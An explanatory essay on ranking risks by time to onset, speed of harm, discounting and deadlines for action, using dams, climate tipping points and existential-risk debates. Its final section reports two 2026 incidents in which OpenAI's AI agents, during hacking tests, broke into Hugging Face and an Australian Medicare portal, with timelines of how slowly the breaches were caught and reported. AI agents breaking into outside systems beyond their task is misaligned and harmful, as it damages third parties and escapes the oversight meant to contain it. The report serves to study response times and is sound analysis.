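# Timeframe and speed of harm as criteria for ranking risks

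## What it means to rank risks, and how time enters

Governments, companies and charities face more dangers than they can deal with at once, so they rank them. Most ranking methods are based on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Many people also consider time, ranking a harm higher because it has already begun, will come soon, or would unfold too fast for anyone to react. They make such arguments in disaster planning, company risk registers, climate policy and the debate over which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) to work on first.

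Suppose a regional government has money for one project. Contaminated water is killing about 20 people a year in one of its towns. An old dam stands above another town, and engineers estimate a 10% chance that it will fail between 20 and 40 years from now. If it fails, 10,000 people will die. A councillor who calls the water "urgent" could mean that people are already dying, that more will die with each month of delay, or that the repair will work only if it starts soon. These are different claims, and the last might be truer of the dam than of the water.

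### Risk and expected loss

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of "risk": an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, its statistical expectation value, and the fact that someone is deciding with known probabilities. Lung cancer, smoking and a smoker's 50% chance of a shortened life can therefore all count as "the risk", and a ranking that mixes these meanings compares unlike things. The simplest approach is to use *risk* only for the possible harm and to describe that harm with separate quantities.

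*Probability* is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period. *Severity* is how bad the harm is if it happens, measured in a unit such as deaths or money. *Expected loss* is the product of the two, so the dam's expected loss is 0.10 × 10,000 = 1,000 deaths. Many risk analysts use "risk" to mean this product, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the influential Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Some philosophers object that the technical definitions leave out things a risk assessment should include.

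The probability in the formula is often uncertain as well. Engineers know from long records how often a well-tried component fails, but for a new type of component they have only expert estimates. Estimates are even less reliable for unprecedented harms that are decades away. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a training programme, responds to Toby Ord's book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). It even claims that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. If that is even roughly right, the date of a distant harm is as doubtful as its probability, and anyone who ranks such harms by time has to rely on both estimates.

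The period over which deaths are counted can change the ranking. Over the next 20 years, the water's expected loss is 400 deaths and the dam's is zero. Over 40 years, the figures are 800 and 1,000. Curtis and Carey (2012), in *Risk Assessment in Practice*, a guide for companies commissioned by the American risk-management body COSO, therefore ask assessors to state a period, such as a year or the life of an asset, for every numerical likelihood. A company that chooses a one-year period in effect leaves out harms expected after that year.

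Analysts must also choose how long to count the consequences of each event, a choice that people forget more easily. Logan, Aven and colleagues, in *The role of time in risk and risk analysis*, separate this period from the time spent watching for events. Their example is Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. The count of excess deaths is 534 if it stops one month after the storm and 1,654 if it runs for six months, because people kept dying from broken infrastructure and other disruption. (The true toll is disputed, but Logan and colleagues set that dispute aside to keep the example clear.) By the longer count, the storm is about three times as severe. Stopping the count early understates harms that do most of their damage late, regardless of when they begin.

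*Residual loss* is the expected loss that remains after the response people would in fact make. Suppose there is an even chance that a later council will rebuild the dam in time. The dam's residual loss is then 500 deaths, not 1,000, and the water again ranks first over 40 years, unless a later council would also have cleaned the water, in which case its expected loss has to be adjusted in the same way. Businesses make a similar distinction between inherent and residual risk, but Curtis and Carey report that companies interpret the terms in conflicting ways. For some, residual risk is what remains with today's controls working as designed, and for others it is what would remain after new measures they are still considering. A distant harm gives other people many years to respond, so the allowance for their response can be large, and much of the disagreement about near and far harms is about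 how large it is.

### Ranking harms and ranking actions

Even a perfect ranking of harms by size would not settle how to spend the next million, because that depends on *marginal value*, the expected loss that one more unit of effort on a risk avoids. Suppose a million buys a filter that prevents 15 of the 20 yearly deaths from bad water for 40 years, avoiding 600 deaths. Spent on the dam, the same million pays for partial strengthening that cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 8%, which avoids 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 expected deaths. The dam is the larger risk over 40 years, with 1,000 expected deaths against 800 from bad water, but the filter is the better use of the money. If the repair instead cut the chance of failure to 2%, it would avoid 800 expected deaths and be a better use of the money than the filter.

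The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Reducing Risk* uses both kinds of comparison to argue for setting priorities by risk. It says that society faces needlessly high risks if it spends finite resources on the smaller problems. It adds that risk estimates also help people compare remedies, since there are several ways to cut the car emissions behind urban smog and several to reduce people's exposure to lead.

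People who compare existential risks usually judge the value of extra work on a risk by its importance (how much solving the problem would be worth), tractability (how far extra effort gets) and neglectedness (how little effort others already make). *A critique of The Precipice* illustrates the difference between a risk's size and the value of working on it with figures of 1 in 6 for extinction through rogue AI and 1 in 100,000 for extinction through an asteroid. On those figures, eliminating the AI risk would be worth nearly 17,000 times as much as eliminating the asteroid risk. But nobody can eliminate either risk entirely, and the ratio doesn't show what an extra researcher could achieve on each. When risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more so, Ord's fallback is to divide resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total. *A critique of The Precipice*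 replies that we sometimes know more about tractability than this assumes. It argues that the mechanism of an AI catastrophe is poorly understood, whereas the science of biological threats is fairly settled and the remaining obstacles are mostly in engineering and policy.

Ranking actions individually can produce a poor combination of them. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, compares two common pieces of advice. One is to choose the set of measures that together reduce risk most, and the other is to score each measure separately and fund them in order until the money runs out. The two conflict when the measures' benefits are uncertain and correlated. For example, if the two top-scoring flood measures depend on the same untried alarm network, a planner following the list would buy both, and both would fail if the network did. A planner who considered the whole set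 might replace one with a lower-scoring measure that works without the alarm. Adding a time score does not fix this, because each measure is still scored separately.

### What "soon", "fast" and "urgent" run together

*Time to onset* is how long from now until a harm begins. For the dam it is at least 20 years, and for the bad water it is zero. *Speed of harm* is how quickly a harm grows from its first effects to its full size. A dam that breaks does its damage within hours, no matter when it breaks.

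Business writers use similar terms that can be confused with speed in this sense. Curtis and Carey define "speed of onset" as the time between an event and when the company first feels its effects. Osundahunsi (2012), in *Effective project risk management using the concept of risk velocity*, uses "risk velocity" to mean the time until a risk hits the project. Both terms measure the delay before damage starts, so a harm could rate as fast on either measure and then grow slowly for years.

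*Warning time* is the interval between the first recognisable sign of a harm and serious damage. *Response time* is how long people need to detect the harm, choose a measure and make it work. Survival can depend on which is longer. If cracks appear two hours before a dam breaks and an evacuation takes six, most people will still be in the valley when the water comes. *Lead time* is how long a preventive measure needs from its start until it takes effect, perhaps six years for a new dam. A short response time is no evidence of a short lead time, because a town that can evacuate quickly may still need years to build a dam.

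The remaining two properties concern what happens after a harm occurs. *Persistence* is how long the harm lasts if nobody repairs it. *Irreversibility* means that no feasible later action can undo it. A polluted lake may stay polluted for a century if left alone but recover within ten years if cleaned, so the pollution is persistent but reversible. Deaths are irreversible even when the event that caused them was brief.

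Disaster agencies have long distinguished disasters by how quickly they develop. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR)'s *Definition* of disaster, part of a terminology that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2017, describes a slow-onset disaster as one that "emerges gradually over time", such as drought, desertification, sea-level rise or epidemic disease. A sudden-onset disaster follows a hazardous event that comes "quickly or unexpectedly", such as an earthquake, a flash flood, a chemical explosion or a transport accident. According to the Platform on Disaster Displacement's *Key definitions*, slow-onset disasters leave more time to plan an evacuation, while sudden-onset ones often call for an urgent humanitarian response.

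The distinction is useful, but "quickly or unexpectedly" combines speed with lack of warning, and a hazard can have one without the other. An eruption that follows weeks of rumbling is quick but not unexpected. Epidemic disease is also an awkward fit among the slow cases, next to sea-level rise, since an outbreak can go from a few patients to full hospitals in weeks. The classification doesn't indicate when a hazard will occur. An earthquake is a sudden-onset hazard whether it comes tomorrow or in two hundred years, and a drought that is killing cattle today is still a slow-onset one.

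Five larger cases show that these properties are only loosely related. Two involve AI and follow a contrast in Ord's book. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord, who finds an AI system seizing control of the future the most plausible existential risk from AI but also names "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which people hand over an ever larger share of power. *Climate tipping points*, by Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, supplies some of the figures for climate change. The collapse of large ice sheets would raise the sea over centuries to millennia, while reaching net zero emissions would take 30 years at best. The other entries are rough judgements, and those for AI are assumptions that define the scenario.

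| Case | Time to onset | Speed of harm | Warning time | Lead time of prevention | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact, predicted decades ahead | Decades, date known | Minutes to days | Decades | Years | Depends on size; could be permanent |
| New pandemic | Unknown, could be this year | Weeks to months | Days to weeks | Months for a vaccine, years for better surveillance | Years |
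| Climate change | None, already under way | Decades to millennia | Decades | 30 years or more to net zero | Centuries or longer |
| Sudden loss of control over AI | Unknown | Hours to weeks | Perhaps none | Unknown | Could be permanent |
| Gradual loss of human influence to AI | Disputed, may have begun | Years to decades | Long, but the signs are ambiguous | Unknown | Could become permanent |

The asteroid and the sudden loss of control are both fast, but the asteroid would give long warning and the loss of control very little. Climate change has already begun and is slow, while the asteroid is far off and would do its damage about as fast as any harm can. So we can't infer how fast a harm will be from how soon it will start. Speed and warning are still related, because the early damage from a slow harm is itself a sign, so slow harms usually give more warning than fast ones. That is why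 the disaster agencies' single distinction works as well as it does for evacuation planning. It works less well for a gradual loss of influence, where people may look at the same early evidence for years and disagree about whether it is a sign of harm.

### The latest date to start

How soon people must act depends on two of these properties together. The *deadline for action* is the latest moment at which a measure can start and still work:

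latest start = onset date − lead time

If a harm is 20 years off and its remedy takes 18 years, work on the remedy has to begin within 2 years. If another harm is 5 years off and its remedy takes 1 year, work on that remedy can wait 4 years. The later harm has the earlier deadline for action, so ranking the two by date of harm gives the opposite order from ranking them by deadline.

Published measures of urgency can rank the same two harms in opposite orders. Lenton and colleagues define risk as probability times damage, and define urgency separately as reaction time divided by the time left to intervene. If lead time stands in for reaction time, the distant harm scores 18/20, or 0.9, and the near one 1/5, or 0.2. Osundahunsi divides a risk's score for probability and impact by the number of days until it strikes. This measure leaves out the time the remedy takes, so given equal scores, the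 near harm comes out four times as urgent as the distant one. Readers of a risk ranking therefore need to find out which definition of "urgent" it uses.

The job with the earlier start deadline should sometimes go second. Suppose a single team must deal with both harms, one at a time. If it begins with the 18-year remedy because that start deadline is nearer, the near harm strikes in year 5, while the team is still busy. If it does the 1-year job first, it can begin the long one at year 1, a year before its start deadline, and finish at year 19. The formula gives the last safe start date for each job on its own, so the order of work also depends on whether the jobs compete for the same people and money.

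In practice, both terms of the formula are ranges. If the distant harm could begin 15 to 30 years from now, the latest start for its 18-year remedy falls between three years ago and 12 years from now. People who wait for a clearer date may miss the deadline. The onset date can also be the wrong date to subtract from. The loss of an ice sheet becomes unavoidable when warming crosses a threshold, long before most of the sea-level rise, so prevention has to take effect before that threshold.

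This is why a slow harm can have a deadline that is close or already past. In 2019 Lenton and colleagues argued that the time left to prevent tipping (the crossing of such thresholds) might already have shrunk towards zero, while they put the time needed to reach net zero at 30 years or more. People might therefore have lost control over whether tipping happens. Global Tipping Points' *Key messages* (2023) similarly say that some thresholds may be crossed in the time that emergency action takes. Neither group concludes that action is now useless. People can still make themselves less vulnerable and affect how fast the harm unfolds, and these measures have their own deadlines. On the estimates that Lenton and colleagues cite, the ice might take ten thousand years to melt at 1.5°C of warming, but less than a thousand above 2°C.

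If a new dam takes six years to build and the danger begins in 20, the council can safely start as late as 14 years from now. Until then, waiting a year adds no harm, as long as the estimates hold and the money will still be there. The water has no single deadline because the harm has already begun, but each year without the filter means 15 more deaths. The expected loss from starting a measure one period later is called the *cost of delay*, and it is the most useful meaning for "urgency". On these numbers, the water is more urgent. If the dam took 20 years to build, it could easily be the more urgent one.

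### Three arguments for putting earlier harms first

None of these properties has an agreed weight. *A critique of The Precipice* imagines two people who disagree about existential risks. One puts AI first because its probability is highest and because it might strike without smaller disasters as a warning. The other puts nuclear war first because it could come sooner and because even a limited exchange would leave humanity weaker against other threats. Ord's book presents all of these as considerations, but the critique objects that it gives no rule for combining them. Each side can therefore weigh them to suit the conclusion it started with. The objection is fair and applies well beyond that book. A time-related property deserves weight in a ranking only if some argument connects it to the loss people could avoid, or to how much that loss matters.

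One argument is that earliness itself matters, so a death this year counts for more than an otherwise identical death in thirty years just because it comes first. This is a claim about value. People often confuse it with factual claims, such as that near harms are more certain or that nobody else will have time to deal with them. Those claims would give a reason to act even if the date itself didn't matter.

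An early harm may also be a *risk factor*, a condition or harm that raises the probability or severity of another harm. If so, it deserves extra weight for the later losses it causes, and how much depends on the strength of the causal link. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave great-power war as his example and guessed that ruling it out would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. He also thought that climate change adds to existential risk more by straining international cooperation than by directly threatening human survival.

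The last argument concerns difficulty of repair. If a harm can't be undone, or does damage for generations, prevention is the only way to avoid the loss, while a harm that people can repair later leaves room for mistakes. This favours the earlier of two harms only when it is also the harder one to repair. It gives no reason to rank the water above the dam, because the deaths the water causes this year and the drownings the dam might cause in thirty years would be equally irreversible.

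## Does an earlier harm matter more because it is earlier?

To test the claim that earliness itself matters, we need two harms that differ only in date. Suppose one flood will drown 100 people this year and another will drown 100 people in 50 years, and both are certain unless someone prevents them. People who put the first flood ahead because of its date are arguing roughly like this:

1. The first flood comes sooner than the second.
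2. A loss counts for less the later it comes.
3. So the first flood is the worse of the two.
4. So money for prevention should go to the first flood.

Step 4 needs some support of its own, since addressing the worse harm isn't always the better use of money. But the argument depends mostly on premise 2.

Economists quantify that premise with a *discount rate*, the percentage by which a loss counts for less with each year of delay. At a rate d, a loss t years away counts for 1/(1 + d)^t of its full size. At 3% a year, a harm 50 years away counts for about 23% of its full size, so the second flood counts as much as 23 deaths today. At 1% a year, it counts as much as 61 deaths today.

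A small change in the discount rate can reverse a ranking. Over 40 years, the bad water and the old dam had expected losses of 800 and 1,000 deaths. If the dam fails in year 30, discounting at 1% a year reduces these to about 660 and 740, so the dam still ranks first. At 3%, they fall to about 460 and 410, and the water ranks first. The two tie at about 2%.

### Four reasons for counting later losses less

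People can agree on a discount rate for different reasons. One is *pure time preference*, the view that a loss counts for less just because it comes later. Only this reason supports premise 2 as it stands. The others depend on facts that are often, but not necessarily, true of later losses.

Future people will probably be richer. If the economy grows by 2% a year, people in 50 years will have about 2.7 times today's income, and losing $1,000 will hurt them less, which is a good reason to discount later losses of money. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book of the same name, Toby Ord accepts that money is worth more earlier and says that this accounts for most of a typical discount rate. But drowning is no less bad for a rich person than for a poor one. And if a war or famine makes future people poorer than us, losing money will hurt them more,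 which is a reason to give their losses more weight.

There may also be nobody left to suffer the later harm. The town below the dam could empty before the dam breaks, or humanity could die out. This possibility justifies a small discount. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. If all such catastrophes meant extinction and the risk were constant, it would be equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.18% a year, and a harm 50 years away would keep 91% of its weight. Most of a 3% rate, or even a 1% rate, would need some other justification.

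The remaining reason for discounting later harms, that forecasts of them are less certain, belongs in the estimate of the harm's probability. An analyst who has already lowered the probability for this reason would count the uncertainty twice by also discounting the harm. An uncertain forecast can also be too low as easily as too high. And a distant event is not always harder to predict than a near one. Astronomers can date the return of Halley's Comet in 2061 far more accurately than anyone can predict next year's oil price.

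### The dispute over pure time preference

Many philosophers reject pure time preference. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, when people live does not affect the value of their happiness. He allowed an exception for our greater uncertainty about how our actions will affect later people, and about whether those people will exist. The economist Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and blamed it on weak imagination.

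Derek Parfit compared time with distance in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). We may know less about how our actions affect people far away, but nobody concludes that a death matters less the farther away it happens. Parfit thought we should treat time the same way, and weigh uncertainty, wealth and special obligations directly where they apply. He also showed how quickly a constant discount rate reduces the weight given to future harms. At 5% a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years.

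Ord has simpler objections to even a 1% rate. Such a rate would make an older brother's life more important than his younger brother's, even if both lives were equally long and good. It would also make what happens in 10,000 years far more important than what happens in 11,000 (about 20,000 times more, by our calculation), and Ord doubts that anyone has that intuition.

One argument against a zero rate is that people now would have to give up too much. If every future person counts equally and investments grow, later benefits can justify almost any sacrifice today. Ramsey's own rule required a nation to save far more than anyone would normally suggest. The economist Kenneth Arrow took this as a reason to let each generation give itself some priority.

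A related defence is based on special ties, since most people think they owe more to their children than to strangers a thousand years away. But a man may care more about his granddaughter in 50 years than about a stranger today, so these ties don't always favour the earlier person. They could justify giving his granddaughter priority, but they don't make the stranger's death less bad. For a government that acts for its present citizens, both arguments may justify some preference for the near future. Neither establishes premise 2, which is a claim about how much the loss itself counts.

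The best-known practical dispute is between two economists of climate change, Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Both built their discount rates from the same formula:

discount rate = pure time preference + η × growth in consumption

Here η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The *Stern Review* (2006), written for the British government, set pure time preference at 0.1% a year, only to allow for the chance of extinction. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, its discount rate was 1.4%. In his 2007 reply, Nordhaus used 1.5% for pure time preference and 2 for η, which gives 5.5% if growth is 2%. A loss 100 years away counts for about 25% of its size at Stern's rate and about 0.5% at Nordhaus's. Stern called for immediate deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus called for modest cuts that would deepen over the century.

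Nordhaus argued that a discount rate should match observed market returns, since money spent on the climate could earn those returns if invested elsewhere. Stern's defenders reply that market rates reflect how living people weigh having money now against having it later. Unborn people take no part in those markets, so the rates can't be used to decide how much harm to them should count.

Pure time preference explains the smaller part of the gap, although the dispute is often described as being about it. Replacing Nordhaus's rate of pure time preference with Stern's 0.1% lowers his discount rate to 4.1%, and the distant loss then counts for 1.8%. This explains a factor of about four out of a gap of more than fifty. The rest comes from η and growth, which reflect the argument about richer people, and that argument applies poorly to deaths. If deaths are discounted for pure time preference alone,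 a death 50 years away keeps 95% of its weight at Stern's rate and 48% at Nordhaus's. That is still a large difference, so a ranking that includes such a preference should state it separately, so that readers who reject it can remove it.

### "We must survive the first risk to face the second"

Another argument for putting the earlier risk first does not depend on discounting. It applies to catastrophes that would leave nothing of value afterwards, such as human extinction. If an asteroid kills everyone in 2040, a plague due in 2060 will have no victims, so it seems we should deal with the asteroid first.

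A small model tests this. Let p1 be the probability of the earlier catastrophe, and p2 the probability of the later one if we survive the first. Let v0 be the value of the time before the first risk, v1 the value of the period between the two, and v2 the value of everything that follows both. Each period counts only if people live to see it:

total value = v0 + (1 − p1)v1 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)v2

Cutting p1 by one percentage point makes us one point more likely to reach the middle period, and from there we have a chance of 1 − p2 of reaching the last one. The gain is 0.01 × [v1 + (1 − p2)v2]. Cutting p2 by one point helps only if we have survived the first risk, so its gain is 0.01 × (1 − p1)v2. Subtracting the second gain from the first shows that the earlier cut is worth more only if

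v1 > (p2 − p1)v2

With p1 = 10% and p2 = 30%, the earlier risk should get the money only if v1 is more than one fifth of v2. Suppose v2 is 100. If v1 is 10, cutting the earlier risk by one percentage point is worth 0.80 and cutting the later risk by the same amount is worth 0.90, so the later risk should get the money. If v1 is 30, the figures are 1.00 and 0.90, so the earlier risk should get it. If p1 is at least as large as p2, any positive v1 is enough to favor the earlier risk.

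An earlier risk and a later one are like two old bridges that a traveller has to cross to get home. Strengthening either bridge won't get her home if the other collapses under her. Her chance of getting home is the chance of crossing the first multiplied by the chance of crossing the second, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. The first bridge's one advantage is that crossing it lets her enjoy whatever lies between the two, which corresponds to v1.

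Ranking extinction risks by how often each would be the cause of extinction can be misleading. If there are two successive risks, each with a 50% chance of causing extinction, the total chance of extinction is 75%. The first risk contributes 50 points and the second only 25, because in half of all cases extinction happens before the second risk arises. The first therefore looks twice as important, but removing either one alone leaves the same 50% chance of survival.

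How much v1 matters depends on how far ahead we count. Suppose the two risks are 20 years apart and every year of human life has the same value. If we count only the 80 years after the second risk, v1 is a quarter of v2, and we should cut the earlier risk. If we count the next 1,000 years, v1 is only 2% of v2, and we should cut the later, larger risk. Pure time preference can reverse the second answer. At 1% a year, v1 is about 22% of v2 even if the future is endless, which is just over the threshold for cutting the earlier risk.

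All this assumes that cutting either risk by one percentage point costs the same. If the same money would instead remove a tenth of either risk, it would take more points off the larger one, and the earlier risk would come first only if v1 were more than twice v2.

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) studies a similar problem in which the order of the risks doesn't matter. A planner divides a budget among several independent risks to maximise the chance of surviving all of them. The best plan favours risks that are cheap to reduce and, other things equal, risks we are less likely to survive. If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

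Few people recognize without help that the same improvement in survival odds adds more to overall survival when it goes to the risk with the worst odds. When 783 study participants each divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks, they spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the risks with the worst odds. The advantage of improving the worst odds is modest when all the risks are small, though. In an online discussion of the study, Elga gave the example of one risk with a 90% chance of survival and another with a 99% chance. A small improvement in the first adds only 10% more to overall survival than the same improvement in the second.

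Ord's way of combining risks in *The Precipice* is close to the two-risk formula with v1 left out. He usually measures the importance of an existential risk by how much it contributes to total risk, the chance that any existential catastrophe happens in the period. On that measure it makes no difference whether a catastrophe comes early or late in the century. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* gives the assumption behind the measure, which is that existential catastrophes differ in probability and hardly at all in severity, because each destroys nearly everything humanity could have achieved. It also notes exceptions, such as a catastrophe that fills the future with suffering. If v2 covers millions of years, leaving out the few decades of v1 costs very little accuracy. (Ord does favour sooner risks, but partly because later people can deal with later ones.)

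The contributions of individual risks don't add up to the total risk, a point Ord made about the conditions that raise existential risk in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). For example, two independent 50% risks give a total risk of 75%. Removing one lowers the total to 50%, and removing the other as well lowers it to zero. How much a risk contributes therefore depends on which others people have already removed, regardless of when each would occur.

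### When later centuries are dangerous too

In the two-risk formula, a large later risk makes surviving the earlier one less valuable. If p2 were 90% instead of 30%, people who survived the first danger would have only a 10% chance of reaching the last period. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad extends this point to an endless series of centuries. He challenges people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, far more so than fighting poverty. He argues that the first belief usually undermines the second, contrary to what most people expect.

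His simplest model comes from Ord. Every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction, so the expected value of the world is

v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% in every century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, and if it is 0.1%, nearly a thousand. Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. If r is the risk per century and v is the value of a century of human life, the action raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r, and a world that survives is worth v/r. The action is therefore worth fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving this century's risk, for example, is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20% or 2%.

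The pessimist's case is even weaker for a cut of one percentage point, which is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% per century but only 0.05v when it is 20%. The problem remains under the more generous assumption that the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 49,950v at 0.2% and 4.5v at 20%. Even removing a tenth of the risk in every century, for ever, would be worth only five-ninths of v if the risk were 20%.

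As Thorstad points out, people who doubt that the far future should dominate our decisions can therefore appeal to high risk instead of pure time preference. But the effect is large only over centuries. A constant risk of 20% per century is roughly 0.2% a year, which reduces the weight of a harm 50 years away by about a tenth and the weight of one 1,000 years away by nearly nine-tenths. This is a reason to give more weight to people alive today relative to the remote future, but hardly a reason to rank a harm in 2030 above one in 2060.

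The main reply is that the danger may last only for a limited period. On this view, which Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis, new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but risk will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Surviving them would then open up a long and safe future. Thorstad calculates what removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth if the risk were 20% per century during the dangerous period:

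| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

So the reply works only if the danger is short and the period after it is nearly free of risk. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

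Ord argues that the dangerous period can't last more than a handful of centuries, because humanity is unlikely to survive such odds for longer. At a risk of one in six per century, the chance of lasting 20 centuries is under 3%. This argument is correct but incomplete, because the period could end in extinction as well as in safety. The reply also needs a reason to expect risk to fall.

Thorstad examines three such reasons and finds each too weak. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds little detail about how this would happen or why it would cut risk so steeply. The second is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety until risk falls towards zero. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists blame technology, and it assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way. The third is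 that people will settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only about one in 10,000 per century, and a hostile AI or an engineered plague could probably reach Mars too. Thorstad sets aside a fourth possibility, that advanced AI could end the danger by managing the other risks. Readers who find this plausible have less reason to accept his conclusion.

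They don't need to be sure of it, either. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 16v, nearly all of it from the favourable case. A sceptic can answer that 10% is far too high for a case in which risk has to rise sharply, drop almost to nothing and stay there for ever. At one chance in 1,000, the value falls to about a quarter of v. The disagreement is then about how likely lasting safety is, which Thorstad's model can't determine.

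Even if the danger is brief, the reply justifies hardly any priority for the earlier of two risks. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, with a risk of 20% in each and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting the first century's risk by two percentage points is worth 16.02v, and cutting the second century's risk by the same amount is worth 16.00v.

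## Speed of harm and the time left to respond

Some people rank a harm higher if it would unfold fast, whatever year it begins. People deal with most dangers by trial and error. For example, a chemical makes factory workers ill, a doctor notices the pattern, and the government bans the chemical. This works only if people can detect a harm, decide what to do and act before it does most of its damage. If the harm happens too fast for that, they learn too late to help its victims but can still use the lesson if they face a similar danger again. The argument is strongest for fast harms that are also permanent, because people may not get another chance to use what they learned.

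### How far a harm grows before the response works

Suppose a harm doubles every T days and the response time is R days. By the time the response works, the harm has grown by

growth factor = 2^(R/T)

If a town needs 12 days to respond to a disease outbreak and cases double every 3 days, they double four times before the town responds, a 16-fold increase. If cases double every 12 days, they increase only twofold. Further delay also does more harm in the faster outbreak. If the town needs 24 days, cases increase 256-fold in the fast outbreak and fourfold in the slow one.

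The growth factor depends only on the ratio of R to T. A harm that doubles every ten years also grows 16-fold if people take 40 years to respond. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a 2020 paper by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg on how to stop catastrophes at different stages, likewise says that what counts as fast depends on how quickly people can respond. New technology may make threats spread faster, but it may also help people react sooner. In the fast outbreak, responding in 6 days instead of 12 cuts the growth from 16-fold to fourfold, and so does slowing the spread so that cases double every 6 days. Slowing a harm is therefore useful even when it doesn't stop the harm, as long as something else eventually will.

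The formula assumes steady doubling, which never lasts. An outbreak, for example, runs out of people to infect. Some harms don't double at all. The bad water kills 20 people a year at a constant rate, so a delay of 12 days would lead to less than one extra death on average. The dam would do its damage all at once. It isn't always obvious which kind of harm we face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention research on sudden jumps in share prices caused by trading algorithms. These jumps look like chain reactions, but a later study found that most of these small crashes came mainly from one large order.

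A harm can grow by a large factor and still be small. An outbreak that grows 16-fold from 2 cases reaches 32, while one that doubles from 1,000 cases reaches 2,000.

### Response times in two AI incidents

R is hard to know before a harm happens, but two incidents in mid-2026 provide some measurements. In both, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another organisation's computers. The targets were Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

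The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI found out | 20 July | By 12 August |
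| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| The organisation found out | Week of 13 July, by itself | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| The organisation closed off the access | By 16 July | 15 September |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about five days of its start. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

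OpenAI had earlier warnings, though. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside its research systems. Staff traced this to a test of the agents' hacking abilities and advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, repaired it, and resumed such tests on 7 July. The breach of Hugging Face began four days later, two weeks after the June alert. The delay therefore came more from underestimating how serious the behaviour was than from failing to detect it. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. But the June activity was inside its own network, and its staff could not have known that the agents would go on to attack another company.

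Most of these dates depend on OpenAI's own account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July.

The Medicare case took far longer, 88 days from the agent's access until the government took the portal offline. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the access and at least another 29 to report it. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took the last five. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish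 investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The delay seems to have done little damage, because the Medicare breach didn't grow and OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept its access. The same delay could be disastrous with a harm that spreads, since a harm that doubled every week would grow about 6,000-fold in 88 days.

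Two incidents can't establish a typical response time, and they probably make detection look quicker than it is. We can measure a delay only after someone has found the incident, so the data leave out similar incidents that are still undetected, whose delays are already longer. OpenAI found the Medicare access only because the Hugging Face breach had led it to review its agents' past activity.

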